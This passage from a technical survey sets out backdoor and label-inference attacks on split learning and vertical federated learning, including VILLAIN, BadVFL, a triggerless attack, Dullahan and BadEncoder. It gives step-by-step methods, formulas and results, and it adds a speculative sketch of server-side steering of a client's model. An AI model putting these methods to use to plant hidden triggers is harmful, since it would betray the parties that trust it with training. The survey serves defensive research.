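| Llama-2-7B | 0.03 to 0.10 | 2 to 7% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.03 to 0.07 | 15 to 21% |

The protection barely affects Llama-3's perplexity but raises DeepSeek's considerably. In the worst case, on a set of programming instructions, DeepSeek's perplexity rose from 4.38 to 5.30. Training only the client's tail gave 5.44 and would not require the client to send a gradient. The protection therefore removed most of the benefit of training the whole network. Miao and colleagues do not report how it affects the accuracy of the models' answers.

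The noise in step 3 gives a formal but loose privacy guarantee. At this setting, even for two gradients one degree apart, the guarantee allows a given output to be about 7,600 times as likely from one as from the other. The evidence for the defence therefore has to come from the experiments. In one of them, the attacker tried to estimate the random scale, which made almost no difference (a ROUGE-L of 0.21 instead of 0.20). SDAR would test the defence differently, because it infers labels from o and the backbone and doesn't try to explain the gradient. Disturbing ∂L/∂o might hinder SDAR by making the backbone worse, but there is no obvious reason why it would stop the attack.

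Cryptography can hide the values themselves. *Split Happens* (2025) combines the U-shape with function secret sharing, in which two servers compute on masked values and neither sees the originals. The paper argues that label inference fails if the attacker controls at most one server and follows the procedure. The client therefore needs two servers that will not collude. *TL++* (2026), a related method for distributed training, also uses secret sharing but gives the labels to its coordinator. It leaves a U-shaped version for future work, partly because that would require choosing between revealing the output gradients and secret-sharing them.

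### Steering the head without labels

A server can still send false gradients when the client hides its labels. The feature-space hijacking attack needs only unlabelled images, but it does not train the model on the main task. Zhu and colleagues found that the client's training loss fell much more slowly under hijacking than under SDAR, which does not interfere with training. SFI kept training the model on the main task by adding the main-task loss, calculated with the client's labels, to the steering loss.

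A U-shaped server could do the same without them. The argument that follows is reasoning from the update rule, without an experiment behind it. In each step, the client computes the true loss and sends ∂L/∂o, from which the server obtains the correct ∂L/∂e. Let S be a steering loss that depends only on e, such as the output of a discriminator that compares the client's embeddings with a surrogate's. The server can compute ∂S/∂e on its own and send the sum. With a learning rate η, the client would then update its head as follows:

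θ_c ← θ_c − η · (∂e/∂θ_c)ᵀ · (∂L/∂e + λ · ∂S/∂e)

This update trains the head to minimise L + λS. The client supplies the part that depends on the labels, and the server adds the rest. Gradient Mirage would not prevent this, because a server that knew about the division by 1,750 could make its steering term 1,750 times larger.

The server does not need class labels to prepare the surrogate head either. It can add a trigger to half of its own images and train the surrogate to distinguish them from the rest. Choosing λ would be harder. A large value would slow the main task, which the client would see in its loss, while a small one might let the task gradient undo the steering.

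Even if steering worked, it would only make triggered inputs produce distinctive embeddings. To complete the backdoor, the backbone would have to map those embeddings to a region of its output space that the client's tail assigns to the target class. The missing labels matter most when the server tries to find that region. A server with labelled auxiliary data could search for it with a surrogate tail, as in SDAR, while one without such data would need some other proxy for the target class.

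## Attacks by clients that hold features but no labels (2023 to 2026)

In vertical split learning, which most papers call vertical federated learning, the label holder runs the top of the network and the attacker is one of the clients that supply features. Like a malicious server in U-shaped split learning, the attacker must link a trigger to a class without seeing the labels.

The client has some advantages over that server. It can see its own features, and it knows which person or item each embedding belongs to, because the parties match their records before training. So it can recognise an example that reappears in a later epoch. But it supplies only part of the input to the top of the network. When it sends a false embedding, the honest clients' embeddings still indicate the true class.

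### VILLAIN: finding the target class and marking it

In *VILLAIN*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) described what they believed was the first backdoor attack on vertical split learning. Their attacker is a single client that knows one example of the target class. Since it can't change any labels, it adds the trigger to examples that already belong to that class, and the label holder's training then links the trigger to the class. The attacker must first find more of those examples, which it does by swapping embeddings. Let e_t be the embedding of the known example and e_i the embedding of an example i whose class the attacker doesn't know.

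1. The attacker sends e_i as normal and records the gradient g_i that comes back.
2. The next time example i appears in a batch, the attacker sends e_t instead and records the new gradient ĝ_i.
3. It assigns example i to the target class if ‖ĝ_i‖ / ‖g_i‖ ≤ θ and ‖g_i‖ ≤ μ, where θ and μ are thresholds.

The test works because a larger loss generally produces a longer gradient. If both examples are cats, e_t fits example i's label about as well as e_i did, and the gradient stays short. If example i is a ship, the loss jumps and the gradient grows. The second condition excludes examples that the network already misclassified. The attacker skips the first several epochs, when training is unstable.

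Swapping every embedding would disturb the training, so the attacker also trains a small classifier on its own embeddings to pick likely candidates. On CIFAR-10 it swapped 14 embeddings in each batch of 128. The attacker then uses the results of the swaps to improve the classifier. The label holder might notice if the same vector were sent repeatedly, so the attacker soon starts drawing the replacement at random from the examples it has already identified.

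The attacker then adds the trigger to the embeddings of some of these examples:

ê = e + M ⊗ (β · Δ), with Δ = (+δ, +δ, −δ, −δ, +δ, +δ, …)

M is a list with a 1 at each position the trigger uses and a 0 elsewhere, and ⊗ multiplies the two lists position by position. The attacker uses the positions whose values vary most between examples. δ is the average standard deviation at those positions, and β is normally 0.4, so the trigger moves each value there by less than half that average. A change of that size is hard to see where the values already vary a lot.

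Two further measures strengthen the backdoor. During training, the attacker leaves out random parts of the trigger and multiplies the trigger's strength by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.2, so the network doesn't depend on one exact pattern. At inference, the attacker uses the full trigger. Before the attack starts, the attacker also trains its own head with a higher learning rate to give its embeddings more influence on the final prediction. The label holder can prescribe a learning rate but can't easily check that a client uses it.

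Bai and colleagues tested VILLAIN on four image datasets and two tables of financial data. Two clients each held half the features, and the attacker poisoned 1% of its embeddings.

| Dataset | Main-task accuracy with the attack | Label-inference accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.9% | 96.1% | 98.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 62.8% | 93.2% | 99.6% |
| ImageNette | 71.5% | 90.4% | 92.8% |
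| Bank Marketing | 90.0% | 94.1% | 97.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 78.4% | 95.2% | 100% |

Label-inference accuracy is the share of examples the attacker assigned to the target class that belonged to it. It doesn't count target-class examples the attacker missed, but an attacker that poisons 1% of its embeddings doesn't need to find them all. The attack lowered main-task accuracy only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.7% in a separate comparison on CIFAR-10.

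The form of the trigger mattered a great deal. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues kept their label inference but used a cruder trigger that overwrote five values with 1, −1, 1, −1, 1. The ASR fell to 23.7%. With the original trigger and an older inference method that was right only 68% of the time, the ASR was 79.0%. They also ran the cruder trigger without the random variations, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the variations.

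ExPLoit recovered nearly all the CIFAR-10 labels when the attacker had all the features, but it was right only 19% of the time when the attacker had half the features. Bai and colleagues suggest that such an attacker can't build a good substitute for the label holder's layers.

VILLAIN weakens as the number of clients grows. On CIFAR-10, its ASR was 98.6% with four clients, 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with sixteen, where the attacker supplied only a sixteenth of the combined embedding. Bai and colleagues point out that vertical split learning usually involves a few large companies, so the results with fewer clients may be more realistic.

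The label holder can try to hide the labels by adding noise to the gradients it returns, but on CIFAR-10, enough noise to cut label-inference accuracy to 20.9% also cut main-task accuracy to 26.5%.

### BadVFL: a trigger in the features

*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) puts the trigger in the attacker's features instead, for example on its half of a picture. The attacker needs more to start with, namely a small labelled set with the same classes as the training data. It runs this set through its own head, trains a classifier on the resulting embeddings, and uses the classifier to guess the labels of the training examples. It then chooses a source class, whose examples it wants the model to misclassify as a chosen target class. To decide where to place the trigger, it uses a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that affect the model most.

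The attacker trains its head f to make triggered source examples resemble clean target examples, by minimising

Σ ‖f(x_s + τ) − f(x_t)‖²

where x_s comes from the source class, x_t comes from the target class and τ is a trigger of limited size. With two clients on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 85% for randomly chosen classes and 89% for the best choice, while main-task accuracy fell by 4% and 5%. Naseri and colleagues found it hard to decide when the attacker should stop inferring labels and start on the backdoor.

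A trigger in the features has to be a valid input, such as legal pixel values, and still have an effect after passing through the head. A trigger in the embedding avoids both restrictions. In some of Bai and colleagues' tests, VILLAIN worked nearly as well with triggers in the features. On CIFAR-10, even the smallest patch gave an ASR of 95.4%. On the larger pictures of ImageNette, however, the smallest patch gave only 41.7%, and it took a patch three times the size to reach 98.7%.

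Confusingly, Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, gave the name BadVFL to a different attack.

### An attack without a trigger

VILLAIN and BadVFL both tamper with training. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, argued that a client doesn't need to. The label holder can't make a prediction without an embedding from every client, so a malicious client can behave honestly until the model is in use and then send whatever it likes. Their attack has four steps:

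1. During training, the attacker follows the agreed procedure and records the embeddings from the last epoch.
2. It runs a few labelled examples through its head, at least one for each class, and uses the results as starting points for clustering the recorded embeddings.
3. It finds the centre of the target class's cluster, ē_t, and prepares false embeddings of the form η · ē_t + noise.
4. At inference, it sends one of these in place of the true embedding whenever it wants the model to predict the target class.

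The factor η makes the false embedding strong enough to outweigh the honest ones. Liu, Lou and colleagues recommend a value slightly above the number of honest clients per attacker, so a little over 3 when one of four clients is the attacker. The noise keeps the label holder from seeing the same embedding each time.

The experiments compared the attack with VILLAIN and with BadVFL by Naseri and colleagues. The attacker knew the label of one example from each class. There were four clients, except on Criteo, a tabular advertising dataset, where there were three. The figures are success rates on the examples the attacker manipulated.

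| Dataset | Triggerless attack | VILLAIN | BadVFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Criteo | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The triggerless attack did not need accurate labels. Its clustering put only 20.7% of the CIFAR-10 examples in the right class, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The attacker needs only one typical embedding of the target class, and a labelled example shows it roughly where in the embedding space to find one. Accurate labels matter more in a selective version of the attack, which changes the prediction only for examples of a chosen source class. The reported success rate of 84.0% for that version on CIFAR-10 excludes examples that the attacker wrongly assigned to the source class.

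Adding clients also weakened this attack, but less than it weakened VILLAIN in Bai and colleagues' tests. On CINIC-10, the success rate was 77.9% with eight clients, 75.1% with sixteen and 54.3% with thirty-two.

The figures that Liu, Lou and colleagues reported for VILLAIN probably don't hold in general. With the same number of clients, Bai and colleagues reported an ASR of 100% on MNIST and 98.6% on CIFAR-10. VILLAIN also reached 98.7% on MNIST when Liu, Lou and colleagues tested it with two clients. They used different networks from Bai and colleagues, divided the features differently, and may have left out VILLAIN's embedding swaps. Their success rates for label inference were almost the same for every attack they compared (about 21% on CIFAR-10), which would be odd if each attack had used its own inference method.

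It is debatable whether the new attack is a backdoor, because the attacker plants nothing in the model. Honest training would have produced exactly the same model. This also explains why defences that look for poisoned training data had little effect. One such defence, anti-backdoor learning, left the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 at 84.1%.

Checking embeddings at inference works better. Liu, Lou and colleagues tested a rule in which the label holder records the longest embedding each client sent after training settled, and later rejects anything longer. Because η makes the false embeddings unusually long, the rule cut the attack's success rate to 0.1% on MNIST and 6.6% on Fashion-MNIST. It was less effective on CIFAR-10 (36.5%) and CINIC-10 (62.8%), where honest embeddings vary more in length.

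The server in U-shaped split learning also takes part in every prediction, so in principle it could replace the correct output with a stored one from the target class. It would first have to work out which stored outputs belonged to that class. Liu, Lou and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

### The same attacks under one set of conditions

The conflicting figures for VILLAIN are part of a wider problem of inconsistent testing. Zhao, Lu and colleagues compared nine attacks by feature-holding clients in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (August 2026) and found that the original researchers had tested them with different networks, optimisers and learning rates. They built a benchmark, BVBench, that runs all nine under the same conditions. It includes CIFAR-10, whose images researchers have to split artificially between parties, and five datasets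 whose features divide naturally, such as heart recordings (PTB-XL) and readings from different sensors.

Zhao and colleagues average the ASR over all classes, including the target class, and over different choices of target. Even a model without a backdoor therefore scores about 1/C, where C is the number of classes. The table compares four of the attacks with this baseline, which follows from their formula but isn't in their results. Two other attacks, BackSplitVFL and LMP, also put the trigger in the embedding.

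| Dataset | Clients | No backdoor (1/C) | VILLAIN | BadVFL (Naseri) | BackSplitVFL | LMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10% | 10.0% | 15.5% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| Satellite | 16 | 25% | 15.1% | 7.9% | 100% | 69.4% |
| KUHAR | 2 | 5.6% | 0.04% | 5.3% | 72.1% | 36.4% |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 20% | 26.3% | 20.4% | 98.8% | 58.3% |
| Vehicle | 2 | 33.3% | 40.9% | 36.6% | 87.6% | 96.2% |
| NUSWIDE | 5 | 50% | 55.3% | 49.9% | 82.0% | 100% |

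By this measure, VILLAIN and Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL barely worked anywhere. An ASR of 55.3% on NUSWIDE looks like a partial success but is close to what an untouched two-class model would score. VILLAIN also did serious damage on KUHAR, where the main-task score fell from 62.9% to 12.4%. (Zhao and colleagues use the F1 score averaged over classes here, so that common classes don't dominate.)

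BackSplitVFL is harder to dismiss because its ASR was at least 72% on every dataset, although its main-task score on Satellite fell from 66.8% to 57.2%. Zhao and colleagues write that no attack performed strongly across all the datasets, which seems harsh on this one. Liu, Lou and colleagues had tested the same attack under the name BASL and found an ASR of only 9.1% on CIFAR-10 with four clients. Results evidently depend heavily on the set-up, and BVBench is just one set-up. It fixes the optimiser and learning rate for every attack and reuses settings chosen for CIFAR-10 on the other datasets. Some settings, such as VILLAIN's gradient thresholds, might need adjusting for each task. BVBench tests attacks without such adjustments, so an attacker who made them might do better.

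These attacks are difficult partly because labels are easier to infer at some stages of training than at others. Zhao and colleagues measured how well gradients and embeddings separated into classes during training. Gradients were informative only early on, while embeddings were useless until the attacker's head had learned to extract useful features. How long that takes depends on the task, and without labels to check against, an attacker can't easily tell which stage it has reached.

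Mistakes in the labels can make an attack much less successful. Reducing label quality by 20% could lower the ASR of an attack called LFBA by more than 25% on datasets where it otherwise worked. On Satellite, LFBA failed even with perfect labels. Success also depends on when training stops. The ASR of another attack, BAEVFL, dropped from 100% to 0% on Vehicle within two epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later.

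Zhao and colleagues also compared triggers in the embedding with triggers in the features. On Satellite, the embedding triggers did better, whether the attacker was one of two clients or one of sixteen. The researchers suggest that a trigger in the features weakens as it passes through the head.

However, strong triggers were easy to detect. Zhao and colleagues scored each embedding by how unusual its largest value was. This score separated triggered embeddings from clean ones almost perfectly when an attack had a high ASR, but only slightly better than chance when the ASR was below 20%. SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL, two defences from 2026, try to filter out poisoned embeddings.

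### How much the attacker has to know

In all these tests, the attackers had the prior knowledge that their methods require. Zhao and colleagues object to that knowledge itself, and sort the attacks by what they assume:

| What the attacker must know in advance | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Examples of the target class | VILLAIN and Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL (one example each), BackSplitVFL and LMP (several), PMP, LFBA, BAEVFL |
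| Examples of every class, or the number of classes | Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL, one version of HijackVFL |
| The class probabilities that the label holder computes at inference | Two versions of HijackVFL, one of which also needs examples of the target class |

They argue that the label holder has no duty to tell the other parties anything about the task, so a realistic attacker wouldn't know what the classes mean, how many there are or which class any example belongs to. They conclude that no existing attack is feasible under these conditions.

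This conclusion follows from the assumptions, because an attack that needs one labelled example is ruled out without any experiment if the attacker isn't allowed to have one. For many projects, the assumptions seem too strict. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an insurer that assesses applicants with the help of a healthcare centre and a company that makes wearable devices. The device company would probably know that it was working with an insurer, and might well ask what its customers' data was for. If one of its employees had applied for a policy, it could also know the outcome of that application, which would give it the one labelled example that VILLAIN needs.

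Liu, Lou and colleagues go further and say that the parties typically share a few training examples beforehand. They offer no evidence for this, and the claim is less plausible when the label is a diagnosis or a suspicion of fraud. Attacks that need an example of every class are also harder to justify as realistic when there are many classes, as in KUHAR, which has 18.

Zhao and colleagues do allow the attacker to learn from the finished model. They suggest that in a practical attack, the attacker could sort the training examples into groups without knowing what the groups meant, and plant a separate trigger for each. Once the model was in use, the attacker would try the triggers and see the results. In the insurance example, it would learn which trigger got an application approved. But an attacker that can see these decisions may also have seen some earlier ones, perhaps from a previous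 version of the model, which would give it labelled examples before training began.

Planting several backdoors at once is difficult. When Zhao and colleagues used BackSplitVFL to target every class in the Satellite dataset, the attack succeeded every time for the most common class and never for the others.

BVBench tested nine attacks but not the triggerless attack, which had appeared six months earlier. That attack needs a labelled example of each class, which BVBench's rules don't allow, but it would be fairly easy to adapt. The attacker could cluster its recorded embeddings without labels, send an amplified centre from each cluster once the model was in use, and watch the model's decisions. This attack plants no triggers, so it would avoid the problem of triggers interfering with one another during training. It is unknown whether it would work on BVBench's more realistic datasets, where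 the amplified embeddings might be as conspicuous as the triggered ones were.

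## Dullahan: a server-side attack without the client's labels (2024)

In U-shaped split learning, the server receives its inputs from the client's head and sends its outputs to the client's tail, without knowing the weights of either. It therefore cannot plant a trigger as directly as a malicious client in vertical split learning, which can write one into the embeddings it sends. Pu, Ding and colleagues (2024) designed an attack for such a server in *A Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Without-Label-Sharing Split Learning*. They published it as SBAT in May 2024 and later renamed it Dullahan, keeping the same four stages and formulas.

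In this attack, the server trains the model honestly, then retrains its own backbone to turn the embeddings of triggered images into outputs that the client's tail assigns to the target class. The server does not change the client's head or tail.

Pu and colleagues describe Dullahan as the first server-side backdoor attack, to the best of their knowledge, on split learning in which the client keeps its labels. They write that the 2023 attack by Yu's group applies only when the client shares its labels, but Liu and colleagues list that attack among those by servers without labels.

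### Honest training, then a changed backbone

Pu and colleagues imagine a financial institution that has plenty of data but little computing power, so it trains its model with a cloud server. The private company that runs the server wants a backdoor it can exploit later.

During training, the company's server computes every output and gradient correctly. Pu and colleagues require this of their attacker because clients may check the gradients they receive, and earlier attacks such as feature-space hijacking relied on false ones. The server only records the embeddings the client sends in the last epoch and keeps a copy of the trained backbone. It carries out the attack after training and changes only the backbone's weights.

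Waiting until training ends also makes the attack simpler. The tail has stopped changing, so a point in the backbone's output space that leads to the target class will continue to do so. The client has stopped sending gradients that might undo the server's changes. The server also doesn't have to deliver the altered backbone to anyone, because the client already sends the server an embedding for every prediction.

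A server in that position could also return false outputs without a trigger, but it would have to know which request to falsify. With a backdoor, an accomplice can mark the request by showing the client's camera a picture with the trigger, and the backbone responds without anyone at the company intervening. The backdoor would also remain in the weights if the company later gave the backbone to the client.

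The attacker holds auxiliary images from the same domain as the client's, about 10% as many as the client has, with no overlap. It may or may not know the structure of the client's head. Pu and colleagues argue that a server can often guess the structure from its own layers, since most people train one of a few popular networks. If it can't, it builds its own head whose output has the same shape as the client's embeddings. In their experiments, this substitute had two or three convolutional layers followed by six residual blocks.

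The four stages supply things that an ordinary attacker would have and this server lacks:

| What an ordinary attacker could use | What Dullahan uses instead | What the server needs to make it |
|---|---|---|
| The first layers of the network | Surrogate head | Recorded embeddings, unlabelled images |
| Training images with the trigger | Recorded embeddings with a trigger embedding written into them | Surrogate head, unlabelled images |
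| The target label | Target anchor | Recorded embeddings, surrogate head, the number of classes, its own images of the target class |
| Clean training images with their labels | Recorded embeddings and the outputs of the original backbone | Recorded embeddings |

### Stage 1: a surrogate for the client's head

A trigger is a pattern on an image, but the backbone takes embeddings as its input. To find out what a triggered image looks like as an embedding, the server trains a surrogate head h together with a discriminator D. It uses the client's recorded embeddings f_c(x) and its own images x′. The discriminator minimises

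log(1 − D(f_c(x))) + log D(h(x′))

which pushes D towards 1 on the client's embeddings and towards 0 on the surrogate's. The surrogate head minimises

log(1 − D(h(x′)))

which falls as D(h(x′)) rises. The two take turns, and h gradually learns to produce embeddings that D can't distinguish from the client's.

Feature-space hijacking uses the same adversarial training in the opposite direction, with the server sending false gradients to push the client's head towards the server's own model. Dullahan trains the surrogate to match the client's head instead, so the server doesn't need to send false gradients.

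Pu and colleagues trained the surrogate for about 200 epochs and note that the server can do this after split training ends. Embeddings from the last epoch work best, because the client's head changes throughout training and training h on older embeddings would make it imitate an outdated version of the head.

The discriminator compares two collections of embeddings, not two embeddings of the same image, because the server never learns how the client's head would embed the server's own images. A surrogate that put cats where the client's head puts dogs, and vice versa, might therefore pass the discriminator just as well. SDAR, the label-inference attack by Zhu and colleagues, guards against this by also requiring the surrogate's embeddings to lead to the right labels. Dullahan's formulas contain no such requirement, so this stage needs no labels, but the surrogate probably matches the client's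 head less closely. In one test, the trained network classified 55% of images correctly with the surrogate head in place of the client's, compared with 81% for the original network. Pu and colleagues considered that good enough for a backdoor. The later stages don't need the surrogate to be very accurate, since they use it mainly to compute averages over many images.

### Stage 2: what the trigger does to an embedding

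The server now adds its trigger, a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the experiments, to each of its n images. It runs the clean image x′_i and the triggered version x*_i through the surrogate head and computes the average size of the change at every position of the embedding:

c = (1/n) · Σ |h(x′_i) − h(x*_i)|

It keeps the positions where c is largest, 50 of them by default. (Pu and colleagues call these positions "bits", but each holds an ordinary number.) The server then needs values to put there, so it averages the embeddings of the triggered images:

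m = (1/n) · Σ h(x*_i)

The trigger embedding consists of the values of m at the chosen positions.

Suppose an embedding has six positions and the server chooses two of them. If the mean changes are c = (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0.3), the server chooses positions 2 and 4, where the changes are largest. If the mean triggered values are m = (0.4, 1.5, 0.3, 1.1, 0.6, 0.2), the trigger embedding is 1.5 at position 2 and 1.1 at position 4.

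Real embeddings are much longer. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the client's head produces 256 × 8 × 8 = 16,384 numbers, so 50 positions are about 0.3% of the total. So few might be enough partly because convolutional layers roughly preserve the layout of an image, so a small square in a fixed place mainly affects the matching part of the embedding.

The selection rule can pick a bad position when the trigger's effect is inconsistent. Suppose a position normally holds 1, and the trigger changes it to 0 in half of the images and to 2 in the other half. The mean absolute change is 1, which may be large enough for the server to select the position. But the mean triggered value is also 1, so the trigger embedding would contain the clean value, which no triggered image produces. A rule that also accounted for how much the triggered values vary would avoid such positions.

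VILLAIN, the attack by clients in vertical split learning, also writes a trigger into selected positions of an embedding, but its attacker can choose the values freely because the attacker sends the embedding. In Dullahan, the client's real head has to produce the trigger embedding from a real picture. The server therefore has to predict the values, and the quality of the surrogate limits how accurate that prediction can be.

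### Stage 3: an anchor in place of the target label

To replace the target label, the server needs a point in the backbone's output space that the tail will assign to the target class. Pu and colleagues call this point the target embedding anchor.

The server finds it in three steps:

1. It runs the recorded embeddings through the trained backbone to get the outputs o_1, o_2 and so on. It sorts these into K groups with K-means, where K is the number of classes, and notes the centre a_k of each group.
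2. It takes its own images of the target class and runs each through the surrogate head and the backbone, which gives the points t_j = f_s(h(x′_j)).
3. For each centre it adds up the distances to these points, d_k = Σ_j ‖a_k − t_j‖, and chooses the centre with the smallest total.

Suppose the backbone's output has two numbers, the task has three classes, and the centres are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The server has two images of the target class, which give the points (3.5, 0.5) and (3, 1).

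| Centre | Distance to (3.5, 0.5) | Distance to (3, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3.54 | 3.16 | 6.7 |
| (4, 0) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| (0, 4) | 4.95 | 4.24 | 9.2 |

The second centre has the smallest total, so the anchor is (4, 0).

The server uses a cluster centre as the anchor instead of the average of its own two points, (3.25, 0.75), because the centres come from the client's real embeddings, while the two points come from the surrogate head and share its errors. The server's images only determine which centre to use, so the surrogate can be somewhat inaccurate without moving the anchor. If it is so inaccurate that the points land nearer to another class's centre, the backdoor will target the wrong class.

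The method relies on the groups matching the classes, as they should if the backbone has learned to separate the classes for the tail. To support this, Pu and colleagues plot the outputs twice, coloured once by K-means group and once by true class, and judge the two plots extremely similar. They do not report a numerical measure of the agreement.

In all of the experiments, the tail was a single linear layer, which provably helps the attacker. A linear layer gives each class a score, and the score of an average output is the average of the individual outputs' scores. If the target class has the highest score for every output in a group, it also has the highest score at the group's centre, so an anchor taken from a clean group is certain to lead to the target class. This is not guaranteed for a tail with several layers, because the region it assigns to a class can bend around the centre, but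 the centre of a compact group would probably still be classified as the target class.

### Stage 4: retraining the backbone

The server now has inputs and desired outputs for both kinds of image. It takes each recorded embedding e_i and makes a triggered copy ê_i by writing the trigger embedding into the chosen positions. It then trains the backbone to make two distances small at the same time:

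‖f_s(ê_i) − a‖ and ‖f_s(e_i) − o_i‖

where a is the anchor and o_i is the output that the original backbone gave for e_i. The first distance teaches the backdoor and the second preserves the main task. Each training batch contains the clean embeddings and their triggered copies in equal numbers. The method doesn't specify weights for the two distances.

Pu and colleagues write the first distance as if the server fed the trigger embedding to the backbone by itself, but the trigger embedding has only 50 values and the backbone needs a full embedding. In their experimental settings, they say they "add" it to the recorded embeddings. This seems to mean overwriting the corresponding values, since the trigger values are averages for triggered images, not differences between triggered and clean ones.

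In the same example, one recorded embedding is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.1), which the original backbone maps to (0.2, 3.9). This output is close to the third centre, so the image belongs to the third class. The triggered copy of the embedding is (0.3, 1.5, 0.5, 1.1, 0.7, 0.1). Before the attack, the backbone might map this copy to (0.5, 3.5), which the tail would also put in the third class. That output is about 4.9 from the anchor at (4, 0). Training reduces this distance towards zero while keeping the clean embedding's output near (0.2, 3.9).

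The second distance starts at zero, because the backbone has not yet changed, and grows only if training changes the backbone's outputs on clean inputs. The server can measure it without labels or any knowledge of the tail. If these outputs stay the same, any tail will make the same predictions from them as before.

Whether the backdoor works on real pictures depends on how closely the triggered copies resemble what the client's head produces. The surrogate may have predicted the wrong values at the chosen positions, and a real trigger also slightly changes other positions, which the copies leave untouched. The backbone has to generalise across both differences. IBAS, the attack that used the clients' labels, instead replaced the client's entire embedding with one from the surrogate. Dullahan changes the client's values at only 50 positions, so the surrogate's errors at other positions don't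 enter the training data.

The server can also leave the first few layers of its backbone unchanged and plant the backdoor in later ones, though it can't plant it in the client's head. Pu and colleagues give the example of a 16-layer network with three layers in the head, eleven in the backbone and two in the tail. The server could treat the fifth layer as the cut and retrain only the last nine layers of its backbone. They conclude that where the client cuts the network makes little difference to the attack. That follows for the retraining, but less clearly for the surrogate, which has to imitate whatever layers the client runs.

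### What the attacker still has to know

Dullahan doesn't need the client's labels, but the server must have images that it knows belong to the target class. In the experiments, the auxiliary data contained equal numbers of every class, which gave the attacker 600 target images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10. The attacker doesn't need labels for the other classes, because the first two stages don't use labels and the third uses only those of the target class.

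How hard this data is to collect depends on the task. Anyone can collect pictures of aeroplanes. To make a door-control system identify strangers as the head of security, the server would need photographs of that person, and their company may have published some. Scans of patients with a rare disease would be much harder to get.

The server must also know the number of classes. The client holds the tail, whose last layer fixes this number, but a company that helps to plan the training would normally be told what the model is for. An attacker who had to guess would do better to guess high. If K is too large, K-means may split the target class into two groups, but the centre of either would still work as an anchor. If K is too small, K-means may merge the target class with another, and the centre of the merged group could fall between the two classes or on the wrong side.

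To estimate its attack success rate before anyone uses the trigger, the server would also need a surrogate tail like the one in SDAR, which requires labelled images of every class.

### Earlier backdoors that lead to a point in feature space

The idea of tying a trigger to a point inside the network instead of a label is older than Dullahan. It comes from work on pre-trained models, where one party trains the early layers and another adds a classifier. The first party has the same difficulty as the server in U-shaped split learning, because someone else owns the last layers.

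Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, planted such backdoors in a "teacher" model that other people download and adapt. Their example is a face-recognition model in which a certain tattoo stands for Elon Musk, although the model can't yet recognise him. The backdoor becomes active when a customer adds Musk to the people the model should know. The attacker computes a representative point φ from the features of some target images, which is their average under the distance the experiments used. It then trains the model on

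ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · ‖F_k(x*) − φ‖²

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, F_k(x*) is the output of layer k for a triggered image, and λ sets the balance. The point φ does the same job as Dullahan's anchor. The attack relies on customers leaving the first k layers unchanged, as the instructions for such models often recommend.

Yao and colleagues' results show that the choice of point can matter a lot. Their attack on handwritten digits succeeded 96.6% of the time with 45 target images, but only 46.6% on average with a single image. One image may be atypical of its class, and φ then reflects its peculiarities. Dullahan should depend less on the number of target images, because it uses them only to select a centre that the server has computed from the client's data. However, Pu and colleagues always used several hundred target images, so this is untested.

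Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, came closer to Dullahan's fourth stage. They attacked image encoders, which turn pictures into features that other people use to build classifiers. The attacker has a clean encoder f, some unlabelled pictures and at least one reference picture of the target class, and trains a backdoored encoder f′ with three aims:

- f′ should give triggered pictures the same features as the reference picture.
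- f′ should give the reference picture the same features as f does.
- f′ should give clean pictures the same features as f does.

The first and third aims correspond to the two distances in Dullahan. Dullahan has no equivalent of the second because its anchor is a fixed list of numbers. In BadEncoder the target is the reference picture's features under f′, which move as f′ changes and could drift out of the target class. When Jia and colleagues dropped the second aim, the ASR in one experiment fell from 99.7% to 59.2%. Without the third aim, the ASR fell to 9.1% and main-task accuracy dropped from 76.2% to 50.1%, partly because the damaged model no longer classified the reference picture correctly. This suggests that the distance for clean embeddings in Dullahan also helps the backdoor work as well as hiding it, although the fixed anchor removes part of the problem.

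BadEncoder also worked with unsuitable auxiliary data, reaching an ASR between 84.8% and 98.2% when the attacker used photographs of food for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. Dullahan is unlikely to tolerate such data as well, because the server in split learning uses its auxiliary images to imitate layers it has never had, whereas BadEncoder's attacker owns the whole encoder and can pass any picture through it.

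A third attack needs no examples of the target class. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, tied triggers in a language model to output vectors chosen in advance, such as a list of ones. They used a second, frozen copy of the model to keep the other outputs unchanged. In their illustration, naming the book *Don Quixote* in an admiring review makes a classifier label the review negative. The attacker can't tell beforehand which class a vector will lead to, because that depends on the classifier someone adds later. Shen and colleagues therefore planted several triggers with different vectors, hoping to cover as many classes as possible.

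| Attack | Layers the attacker controls | Where the trigger leads | Examples of the target class | When the victim trains the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | From the input to layer k | Average features of the target examples | 1 to 50 | After the attack |
| Shen and colleagues | Whole language model | Vector chosen in advance | None | After the attack |
| Jia and colleagues | Whole image encoder | Features of a reference picture | One or more | After the attack |
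| Dullahan | Middle layers only | Centre of a group of recorded outputs | 500 or 600 | Before the attack |

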